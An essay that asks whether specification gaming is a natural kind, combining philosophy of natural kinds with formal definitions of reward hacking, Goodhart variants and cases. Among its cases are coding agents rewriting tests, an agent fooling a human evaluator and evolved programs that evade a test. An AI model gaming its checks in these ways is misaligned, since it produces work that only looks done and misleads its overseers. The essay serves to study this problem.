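# Is Specification Gaming a Natural Kind?

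## What specification gaming is, and why it matters whether it is one kind of thing

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the stated terms of an objective but misses what its designer wanted. Researchers have reported it in circuits and programs produced by simulated evolution, in agents that learn by trial and error, and in language models that write code. These systems work very differently, and whether the behaviour is the same phenomenon in each is an open question. The answer determines how much we can learn from the known cases about future systems.

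The best-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on the game using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring it more of a numerical reward. Most people who play CoastRunners take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game doesn't directly reward progress round the course, and players instead earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

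Instead of finishing the course, the trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing its path to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way down the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

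An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores highest, in this case the reinforcement-learning algorithm. The proxy is the score that a computer calculates and the optimizer tries to raise, here the points. The target is the outcome the designers wanted the proxy to stand for, here a fast finish. Training produces a policy, which is a system's rule for choosing its actions or, more loosely, one of the candidate solutions the optimizer can reach. An exploit is a particular way of raising the proxy without serving the target, such as circling in the lagoon.

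The usual definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, whose *Specification gaming* (2020) calls it "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition doesn't mention machinery, and their first two illustrations are King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and a student who copies a classmate's homework. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, used a narrower label. It lists the boat post under "reward gaming", the problem of agents that introduce or exploit errors in a reward function. The 2020 definition requires only an objective, so it also covers systems that have no reward function. One evolutionary search, which selected circuits for their ability to oscillate, produced a circuit that worked as a radio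 and picked up oscillations from nearby equipment. A coding agent, meaning a language model that writes, runs and edits software over many steps, can get a faulty program through its tests by altering the tests.

Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, and the source of the problem varies among them. An agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, which left out part of the task, and it flipped the red block over instead. A bug in a simulator allowed a robot that was supposed to learn to walk to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. In a grasping task, where the reward came from human judgements, the agent hovered its hand between the camera and the object so that the evaluator mistook this for a grasp. Even the boat's behavior has been explained in two ways. Krakovna and colleagues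 attribute it to badly designed shaping rewards, the small rewards that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn, whereas OpenAI describes the points as the game's own scoring.

They also expect these problems to become harder as AI systems improve, because a very good algorithm may reach an intricate solution that a poorer one would never find. A weaker learner that never found the lagoon might well have completed the course. This reasoning is plausible, but it extrapolates from recorded cases to optimizers that nobody has observed, and a list of examples supports that extrapolation only if the category behind it is of the right sort. The list cannot establish that it is, because its compilers chose each entry for fitting the definition. It shows that such behaviour occurs in many settings, but not how often it occurs or whether the settings have anything else in common.

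### Categories that support inference

Philosophers call such a category a natural kind. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, warns that the word "natural" is misleading, because here it means the opposite of "arbitrary" and does not exclude social things or artefacts. The members of a natural kind can also be events, as with ionization, or processes, as with photosynthesis. A type of machine behaviour could therefore be a natural kind. Khalidi contrasts the atoms of uranium-238, which form a real grouping, with the atoms of all elements whose English names begin with "b", which form a spurious one because nothing else follows from the property they share.

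Most philosophers accept projectibility as the test for a natural kind. Khalidi defines it as a relation between two predicates: P is projectible relative to Q if and only if learning that something is P gives legitimate inductive grounds for concluding that it is also Q. If a sample is beryllium, we can infer that it melts at 1560 K, and the inference holds for beryllium that nobody has yet dug up. Khalidi's laptop and pineapple may both have a mass of one kilogram, but we can infer only trivialities from that, such as that each weighs less than two kilograms.

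Q must be something that doesn't already follow from the definition of specification gaming. The definition implies that some proxy and some target diverged, just as "one kilogram" implies "under two kilograms". Informative candidates for Q include the claims that exploits become more common as the optimizer gets stronger, that human feedback during training removes them, and that a system that games one task will game others. Each of these could be true of some cases and false of others.

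According to Khalidi, projectible categories work because properties in the world are "sticky" and turn up together. Theories of natural kinds differ over why they do. Essentialists say that all members of a kind share a set of properties, usually internal and microscopic, that are necessary and sufficient for membership. On the homeostatic property cluster view, a causal mechanism keeps a set of properties together, even if not every member has all of them. A functional kind groups things by what they do, even if they are made of different materials and work by different mechanisms, or realizers. Promiscuous realism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists as a main account alongside essentialism and cluster kinds, allows many equally real ways of sorting the same things. Microscopic essentialism can't make specification gaming a natural kind, since an evolved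 circuit and a language model share no relevant microstructure.

### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a projectible category cannot be recognised by its form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out his argument. A piece of copper that conducts electricity is evidence that all copper conducts, but a man in this room who is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are third sons. Both generalizations extend an observed instance in the same way, so the difference cannot lie in their syntax.

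Goodman's emeralds make the difficulty sharper. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a future date *t*, say the first day of 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. If a gemmologist examines many emeralds before *t* and finds them all green, they are all grue as well. The records therefore contain exactly as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But for an emerald first examined after *t*, the green hypothesis predicts green and the grue hypothesis predicts blue. These predictions cannot both be true, yet the same records support them equally, and anyone can invent endlessly many more words like "grue".

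Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so in their language the definition of "green" mentions the date. Because the two vocabularies are symmetrical, no rule about the form of definitions can pick out the good one.

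Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have often used "green" in successful projections and "grue" has no such record. Quine (1969) held that a predicate is projectible when it applies to every member of some kind and to nothing else. On his view, green emeralds are a kind because they resemble one another more than grue ones would if only one of them were green. He added that the general notion of similarity has a dubious scientific standing. Khalidi suspects that the riddle in its most general form may have no satisfactory answer, so he turns to a question he finds more tractable, what holds together the clusters of properties that we do know.

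Entrenchment does little to support specification gaming as a category, since the term is young. Goodman's riddle also arises here in a less contrived form than it does with emeralds. Every exploit on record is one that somebody noticed. The record fits the hypothesis that people can spot exploits when they look, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they can spot only those by optimizers below some level of skill. Nobody seriously expects emeralds to change at *t*, but there is some reason to take seriously the possibility that people will miss exploits by more skilled optimizers, because the grasping agent's exploit consisted in looking right to the person judging it. Counting more noticed cases will not distinguish the two hypotheses. To do that, we need to understand why some exploits escape notice.

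### Family resemblance

A word can also be useful without picking out a kind. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued this about the word "game" in a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations*. Shawver reprints the passage with a commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein tells the reader to look at games rather than assume that they must all have something in common. Board games and card games have many features in common, and ball games share some of these but not others. Patience has no competing players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of the other features. The similarities form an overlapping network, which Wittgenstein compares to the build, eye colour and gait that recur unevenly across a family. He adds that a thread is strong because many fibres overlap,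 though no single fibre runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein thought it was playing with words to say that all games share the disjunction of their features (this one or that one or the other). Khalidi also rejects mere disjunctions, but his objection is that if two members of a supposed kind share no properties, there seems to be no reason to count them as one kind.

Unlike "game", specification gaming has an explicit definition, so all its cases share at least one feature. Wittgenstein allows for this, since he accepts that we can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose. But the boundary guarantees only that the cases share the feature used to draw it, just as all one-kilogram objects share a mass. A family-resemblance view of specification gaming must therefore concern the features beyond the definition. The boat and the flipped Lego block both involve a reward that omitted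 something. The grasping hand and the test-altering coding agent both get past a check on their work. The sliding robot and the evolved radio both depend on a quirk of their surroundings that their designers had not anticipated. On this view, some cases share further properties, but no further property is common to all of them.

*Family resemblances and criteria*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, disputes the usual reading of Wittgenstein, on which games form a family because they resemble one another. In actual families, people are related first, and some of them look alike as a result. Cases of specification gaming with only patchy similarities may therefore have a common origin or not, and we can find out only by studying their causes.

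### Three verdicts and what each permits

Suppose a forecaster has to predict how a future coding agent will behave when its tests capture only part of what the user wants, and whether human feedback during training would help. Two older observations look relevant. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles. But the grasping agent was trained on human feedback and learned to fool the human.

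If specification gaming is one kind, the forecaster can pool both observations as evidence on the same question. Together they suggest that feedback removes some exploits and encourages others, and each new case, from any optimizer, refines the estimate. The forecaster could also expect, without separate evidence, that stronger coding agents will find more exploits, and a remedy that had worked in several settings would be a reasonable bet in the next.

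If instead several kinds share the name, findings hold only within each kind. A gap in a scoring rule and a weakness in a human judge might be two different problems, with feedback fixing the first and creating the second. An average over both would then describe neither. The forecaster has to establish which group the new agent belongs to before drawing on any past case. The agent may belong to more than one group, or to one with no recorded members. For a group with no recorded members, the forecaster can learn nothing from past cases except the definition.

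The last possibility is that specification gaming is not a kind at all. The philosopher Renford Bambrough, whom *Philosophical Investigations 65ff* quotes, described the nominalist as someone who says that games "have nothing in common except that they are called games". The equivalent view of specification gaming is that its cases have nothing in common except that the designers did not get what they wanted. A forecaster who accepts this learns from the boat only that such disappointments happen, and must study each new system from scratch. The term could still be useful as a reminder to check objectives for loopholes. Khalidi illustrates the anti-realist outlook with the different ways American and British butchers cut up a cow. Each scheme serves its purpose, and neither can be said to follow the real joints.

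Specification gaming could be both one kind and several kinds, at different levels. Massive objects are arguably a kind, since they all exert a gravitational force on one another, and electrons are a narrower kind within it, with a charge and a spin that massive objects in general do not share. Similarly, the link between stronger search and more exploits might hold for all specification gaming, while the effect of human feedback might hold only for some of it. Forecasters therefore have to weigh the evidence separately for each property they want to extend to new cases.

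## The structure all the cases share: a proxy, a target and pressure on the proxy

The best argument that specification gaming is one kind rests on the structure its cases share, whatever mechanism produces them. The boat, the evolved radio and the test-altering coding agent each involve a proxy, a target and an optimizer that increases only the proxy. Several researchers have described this structure mathematically. Anything that follows from the structure must hold for every case that has it, including cases involving optimizers that nobody has built yet.

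### When a higher score means a worse outcome

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offer what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, by which they mean poor performance on the true reward function as a result of optimizing an imperfect proxy. This is specification gaming in systems that have a reward. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, the action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and a reward function assigns a number to the result. A policy's return is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Each policy π has a return P(π) under the proxy and a return T(π) under the target.

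The proxy and the target are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π). Moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, they are unhackable over that set.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher score is worth less to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' value can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that rewards them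 equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5.

This robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Most reinforcement-learning agents choose actions with probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, and for them almost no proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly a policy together with every slight variation on it. On such a set, a proxy and a target are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or if they are equivalent, ranking all the policies in the same order. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the target return.

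The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so the return from any reward function rises steadily in one direction across the space. If the proxy return and the target return rise in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that step. The same argument applies to policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, and to nearly deterministic policies, because both groups contain an open set.

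For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that every target has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement omitted, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, any non-trivial reward either only rises or only falls along that line, so two such rewards must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

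This difference matters because specification gaming is supposed to cover several types of optimizer. A search over deterministic programs of limited length has finitely many candidates, whereas training adjusts a neural network's action probabilities almost continuously. The impossibility result therefore applies more directly to a learning agent than to an evolved program. An evolved program can still game its proxy, because the theorem about finite sets guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, and the designer may well have chosen another one.

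The formal account must also cover the robot that slid along the ground with its legs hooked together, a case where the fault was in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats reward hacking as another name for specification gaming, and divides cases into those with a flawed reward signal and those with an environment that permits too much. Designers usually have to revise the reward in the first group and fix bugs or add constraints in the second. But the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

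*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* brings both groups under one definition. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models (rules for what each action leads to), such as a simulator and the real world. The pair is exploitable if some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. A hackable proxy has the same form, because two ways of valuing policies rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent valuations must disagree in this way on any set of policies that contains an open set, and the result by Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case. The parallel between flawed rewards and flawed simulators fails on finite sets of policies, where the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator.

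### Comparison with a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this notion of a good proxy far too restrictive, since hardly any realistic proxy could meet it. They want a definition that solves two problems. First, optimizing the exact negative of the target lowers the target, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable stand-in for the target. Second, when optimizing a proxy leads to a mediocre result, the definition needs a threshold that separates mediocre from hacked. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, starts from the racing boat and remarks that "you kind of know it when you see it", an intuition the definition is meant to replace.

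It solves both problems with a baseline policy, which represents the behaviour the designers had in mind, or had data on, when they produced the proxy. A reward function is a proxy if it correlates positively with the target over the states and actions the baseline policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy gets a lower target return than the baseline. The proxy is hackable if at least one of the policies that maximize it has such a lower return.

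In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the target is a short total commute time. When the self-driving cars drive much as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. After training on average speed alone, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so vehicles already on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely.

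Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments: the traffic simulator, a pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown rules, insulin dosing for diabetes, a language model trained on a learned model of human preferences, and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. In all five, the proxy correlated with the target under the baseline, and training on the proxy alone pushed the target below its baseline level. The insulin policy's target return fell from about −73,000 to −599,000, and the language model's from 16.4 to 9.2. But earlier researchers had presented the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments as examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits recognised cases and are weaker evidence of how it classifies doubtful ones.

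### Four policies, two definitions

An invented example shows where the definitions differ. A user asks a coding agent for a program with ten features, and twelve automated tests check the result. The proxy is the number of tests passed, and the target is the number of features that work. Four of the tests contain errors, so a fully correct program passes only eight. Training could lead the agent to any of four policies.

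| Policy | Proxy | Target | Gaming under Skalse and colleagues' definition | Gaming under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: the agent before this training | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Intended: write a correct program | 8 | 10 | – | – |
| Exploit A: rewrite the tests so that they always pass | 12 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Exploit B: build six features and hard-code the other answers | 12 | 6 | yes | no |

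Compared with the intended policy, both exploits raise the proxy from 8 to 12 and lower the target, from 10 to 1 for A and from 10 to 6 for B. Both therefore count under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Laidlaw and colleagues compare exploits with the baseline, which has four working features. Assuming the proxy passed their correlation condition, A counts as reward hacking because it leaves the user worse off than before. B does not count, even though half of its test results are fake, because it delivers two more working features than the baseline. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes Laidlaw's definition as the less strict of the two.

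Under the informal definition from Krakovna and colleagues, gaming fails to achieve the intended outcome. That definition would probably include B, because the user asked for ten features and got six. Estimates of how often coding agents game their tests will therefore depend on the definition, even if everyone agrees on what each agent did.

Each formal verdict also depends on a choice that the numbers don't determine. B no longer counts under Skalse and colleagues' definition if the intended policy is removed from the set, because both proxy and target rise between the baseline and B. B does count under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the baseline is a better policy, with seven working features. The choice of baseline matters for the boat too. It fails to finish the race, so it does worse than a baseline of human players. But if the baseline were the untrained agent, which presumably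 didn't finish either, the boat's target return would be no lower and the definition would exclude the best-known case. Both definitions also assume that somebody has already decided whose intention the target records.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise both on these grounds. Knowing that a proxy is hackable is not enough to know whether the policy it leads to is beneficial or harmful. The baseline in Laidlaw's definition is a free parameter, so a policy can do worse than a very good baseline without being harmful. A single baseline also gives no scale, so policies that fall just below it and far below it are classed together. The paper instead proposes two reference points, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent and the value, usually far lower, of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the coding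 example, suppose that without the agent the user keeps a program with four working features, while an unrelated program would have none. Exploit A, which leaves one working feature, then destroys three quarters of the difference. This measures harm well, but it was not meant to decide which harmful policies are cases of specification gaming.

### Four reasons for a proxy to fail

None of these definitions explains why the proxy and the target diverge. The usual short answer is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) that the law "is not a single phenomenon". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the paper he was announcing,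 distinguishes four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart happens with any inexact proxy, because the proxy is partly noise and selecting the highest scores selects for large errors as well as real merit. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player of six foot three. If the proxy is the sum of the target and random error, both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 10 points above average on the proxy will typically be only 5 above average on the target. This variant seems the easiest to deal with because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, we can use Bayesian statistics to discount the scores accordingly.

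Whether discounting is enough depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the sum of target and error, but varies the distribution of the errors. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, very large errors are more common than very large target values. Proxy and target then become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing a still higher score tends to lower the target value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes these degrees of severity in a way that doesn't depend on the learning method.

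In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the system into conditions unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and target. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the first, the proxy is a simplification whose errors are small in the ordinary range and grow outside it. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some threshold. The racing boat fits the second form fairly well, since points accompany progress for players who are trying to race but are unrelated to it in the lagoon. Such a change can be abrupt, so extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

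Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that is only correlated with the target, such as a person who takes up basketball to grow taller after noticing that tall people play it well. In the plainest form, someone manipulates the measure itself, as when a teacher changes a pupil's grades. The coding agent that rewrites its tests does much the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler version in language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned model of human preferences may reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

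Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent, with its own goals, that responds to the proxy. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A trained system counts as an adversary in this sense if it actively manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that the regular trends it measured might break down once models were powerful enough. This directly limits projection, because trends measured without adversarial behaviour may not extend to settings with it.

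Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the variants often occur together, and their definitions leave some cases unclear. For example, the grasping hand that blocked the camera manipulated a measure, but one could also say it responded to an incentive. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a different classification by Pan and colleagues, which is based on the designer's error. The designer may give the right considerations the wrong weights (misweighting), use a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed instead of commuting time (an ontological error), or measure too narrow a part of the situation (a scope error).

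The four mechanisms do not correspond to types of optimizer. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one form of the pressure they describe, so an evolved program and a learning agent can fail for the same reason. Two reinforcement-learning agents can also fail for different reasons, as the boat and the grasping hand seem to. If the mechanisms are the real kinds, sorting cases by the technology that produced them will group cases of different kinds and separate cases of the same kind.

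### Whether the shared form is trivial

A sceptic can reply that the definition guarantees this unity, since it admits only cases in which a proxy and a target diverged. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues seems to strengthen this objection. If nearly every proxy is hackable, then the boat's points share hackability with many rewards that never caused trouble, so hackability can't explain why some rewards led to exploits and others did not.

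Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and note that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice up to then. They also report an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies on purpose and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. If the theorem extends to environments of that kind, all nine proxies were probably hackable, so something other than hackability determined which ones were hacked. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy can count as hackable because of a policy that scores badly on it and very well on the target. Training is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot, which will not solve climate change by accident.

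This objection succeeds against hackability alone. Knowing that a proxy is hackable lets us conclude almost nothing further, so hackability looks like a spurious category under Khalidi's test. But the formal work covers more than hackability, and some of its results don't follow from the definition of specification gaming.

One of them concerns the length of plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, ε, and ignores reversals in which the gap between the two policies is no larger than ε under one of the two models. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest difference between the simulator's and the world's probabilities for what happens next, no reversal exceeds ε as long as the planning horizon is shorter than √(ε/δ). The horizon is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. The tolerance needed grows with the square of the horizon.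 With δ at 0.0001, the bound allows reversals of up to 0.01 at a horizon of 10 steps and up to 1 at 100 steps. The bound depends only on the two models, so it holds for every optimizer that searches policies in such a setting.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents all possible policies as a solid with flat faces. Training moves through the solid in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest, and the target may rise as well at first. When the path reaches a face it has to turn, and the target may then start to fall while the proxy continues to rise. Whether the target falls depends on the angles between the two rewards and the faces. This fits a pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe in earlier experiments, where proxy and target improved together until the target suddenly collapsed.

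Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most practical result, since it suggests where to look for exploits. They prove a lower limit on how much an optimized policy improves the target over the baseline:

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the baseline, and r is the correlation between proxy and target there. χ² measures how far the policy's states and actions differ from the baseline's, and it grows quickly when the policy spends time where the baseline rarely goes. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 3, the target must improve by at least 2.25 if χ² is 4. If χ² is 100, the bound allows the target to fall by as much as 3.75. There is no guarantee if the policy goes where the baseline never goes. A high proxy score is therefore fairly trustworthy when the policy stays close to the baseline, but it needs inspection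 when the policy moves far from it.

The researchers also tested the remedy this implies, which is to train on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the baseline's behavior. With the best penalty setting, the target return was higher than the baseline's in all five environments, from traffic to the language model. The success of one remedy in such different tasks is some evidence that the shared form supports inference. The evidence is limited because all five systems used reinforcement learning and the researchers chose the best penalty by looking at the target, which a real designer could not do.

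Even when the shared structure indicates what to measure, measuring it requires knowledge of the particular case. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a sensor that reports how many cells look clean. The cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. Over 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that used the rug averaged 24.0 on the sensor and removed no dirt, while an honest policy averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 patches, so nobody could tell the two apart from the sensor's score. An agent trained on the sensor alone also disposed of no dirt.

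Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for keeping it until the end of the episode, the two acts that account exactly for the difference between proxy and target in this grid. The new agent stopped using the rug and disposed of two of the four patches. It had also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Osei could write the penalty only because the two ways of cheating were already known.

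The general results have a similar gap. To apply them, a forecaster needs to know the thickness of an error's tail, the distance from a baseline or the mismatch between a simulator and the world. A forecaster can't work these out just from knowing that a case has a proxy, a target and an optimizer. They depend on how the particular optimizer finds its exploits, and an evolved circuit may have no natural baseline.

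## How exploits arise in evolved programs, reinforcement-learning agents and coding agents

For an exploit to arise, some process must first produce it, and something must then make it a lasting part of the system. Five questions help to compare how this happens across optimizers. Where do new candidates come from? What signal selects among them? What does the system retain? Does any part of the system represent the score, or what the designer wanted? Does the behaviour continue after scoring stops? The answers can differ even for two exploits that look alike. When they do, a finding about one exploit will carry over to the other only if it depends on the steps they share.

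### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

The evolved radio came from an experiment that Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, and engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor. Large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator without capacitors. He used a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. A computer set the switches from a stored list of settings, called the genotype, then measured what the physical circuit did.

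A genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, produced the new circuits. In each generation, the computer ranked the circuits by score, carried the best over unchanged, and bred mostly from the higher ranks by splicing two genotypes together at a single point. Random mutations introduced settings that neither parent had.

The score, or fitness, was the strength of the output, *a*, plus a second term whenever the output's frequency, *f*, was above 60 hertz:

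fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

The computer took 20 samples over two milliseconds and averaged them to get *a* and *f*. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies in the sample, and *k* is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. A strong output earned points even if it was only noise. Layzell allowed this because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance, as his preliminary runs had confirmed. A score for oscillation alone therefore gave evolution nothing to start from.

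Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers that happened to be steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a very high impedance, which made the circuit so sensitive that its output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

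Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that one key mutation had let the radio frequencies in. If so, the mutation raised the circuit's score at once, because amplified noise was already earning points. The exploit could therefore evolve without any foresight that radio signals would help.

The computer calculated the score outside the board and no input carried it back to the transistors, so no part of the circuit represented it. But blind variation can still produce behaviour that looks like awareness of a test. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2001 experiment in which Wilke and colleagues bred self-copying computer programs and tried to keep their copying speed from increasing. The researchers tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose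 anyway, because some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs typical of the test, and so passed it. These programs needed no notion of a researcher or a rule, because selection kept any program that happened to stop copying when it received those inputs.

A finished circuit is a stored design that doesn't need the score to keep working, but it may depend on its surroundings. Layzell had earlier found circuits that used the oscilloscope's connection as part of their wiring and failed when he unplugged it. Some of the real oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of evolutionary-algorithm researchers' anecdotes, describes a circuit that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of one chip. If breeding continued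 without selection, random mutations would presumably destroy the radio eventually.

### Trial and error in games

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

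Chance produced new behaviour here too, through the agent's choice of actions. The policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability, so the agent sometimes does something unlikely. The learning algorithm then makes actions a little more probable if more reward followed them than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Reinforcement learning assigns credit to separate actions within a game, whereas a genetic algorithm scores a circuit as a whole.

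After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further developments, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent that gripped the box underneath it could move itself and the box together. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

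It is debatable whether this box surfing counts as specification gaming, since the seekers were rewarded for seeing hiders and did see them. OpenAI's post about its experiment mentions unintended uses of the physics engine, while the paper presents surfing as one of six stages of strategy. An earlier exploit is a clearer case. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the first version of the world had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and back away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

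Jakob Foerster, who worked on a set of StarCraft II battles for testing teams of learning agents, contributed a similar account to the collection. Each agent controlled one unit. The reward rose during training, and the team took this as progress until they watched the battles. The units had learned to run out of the area in which the agents controlled them, and the simulator then handed them over to StarCraft's built-in game AI, which fought fairly competently. This habit could take hold because the algorithm reinforces actions that are followed by reward, and the retreat was followed by whatever reward the built-in AI went on to win. The team changed the boundary rules to stop the handover.

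An agent's behavior before reinforcement learning affects which exploits it finds. In another case from *AI Finds A Way*, OpenAI researchers trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The agent learned to click on a recipe and close the inventory at the right moment, which made an item appear without being crafted, and the reward function counted the item as obtained. A version that had imitated only the first minutes of human games, where players craft their basic tools, didn't develop this habit under the same kind of training. The researchers hypothesize that its stronger grounding in ordinary crafting protected it.

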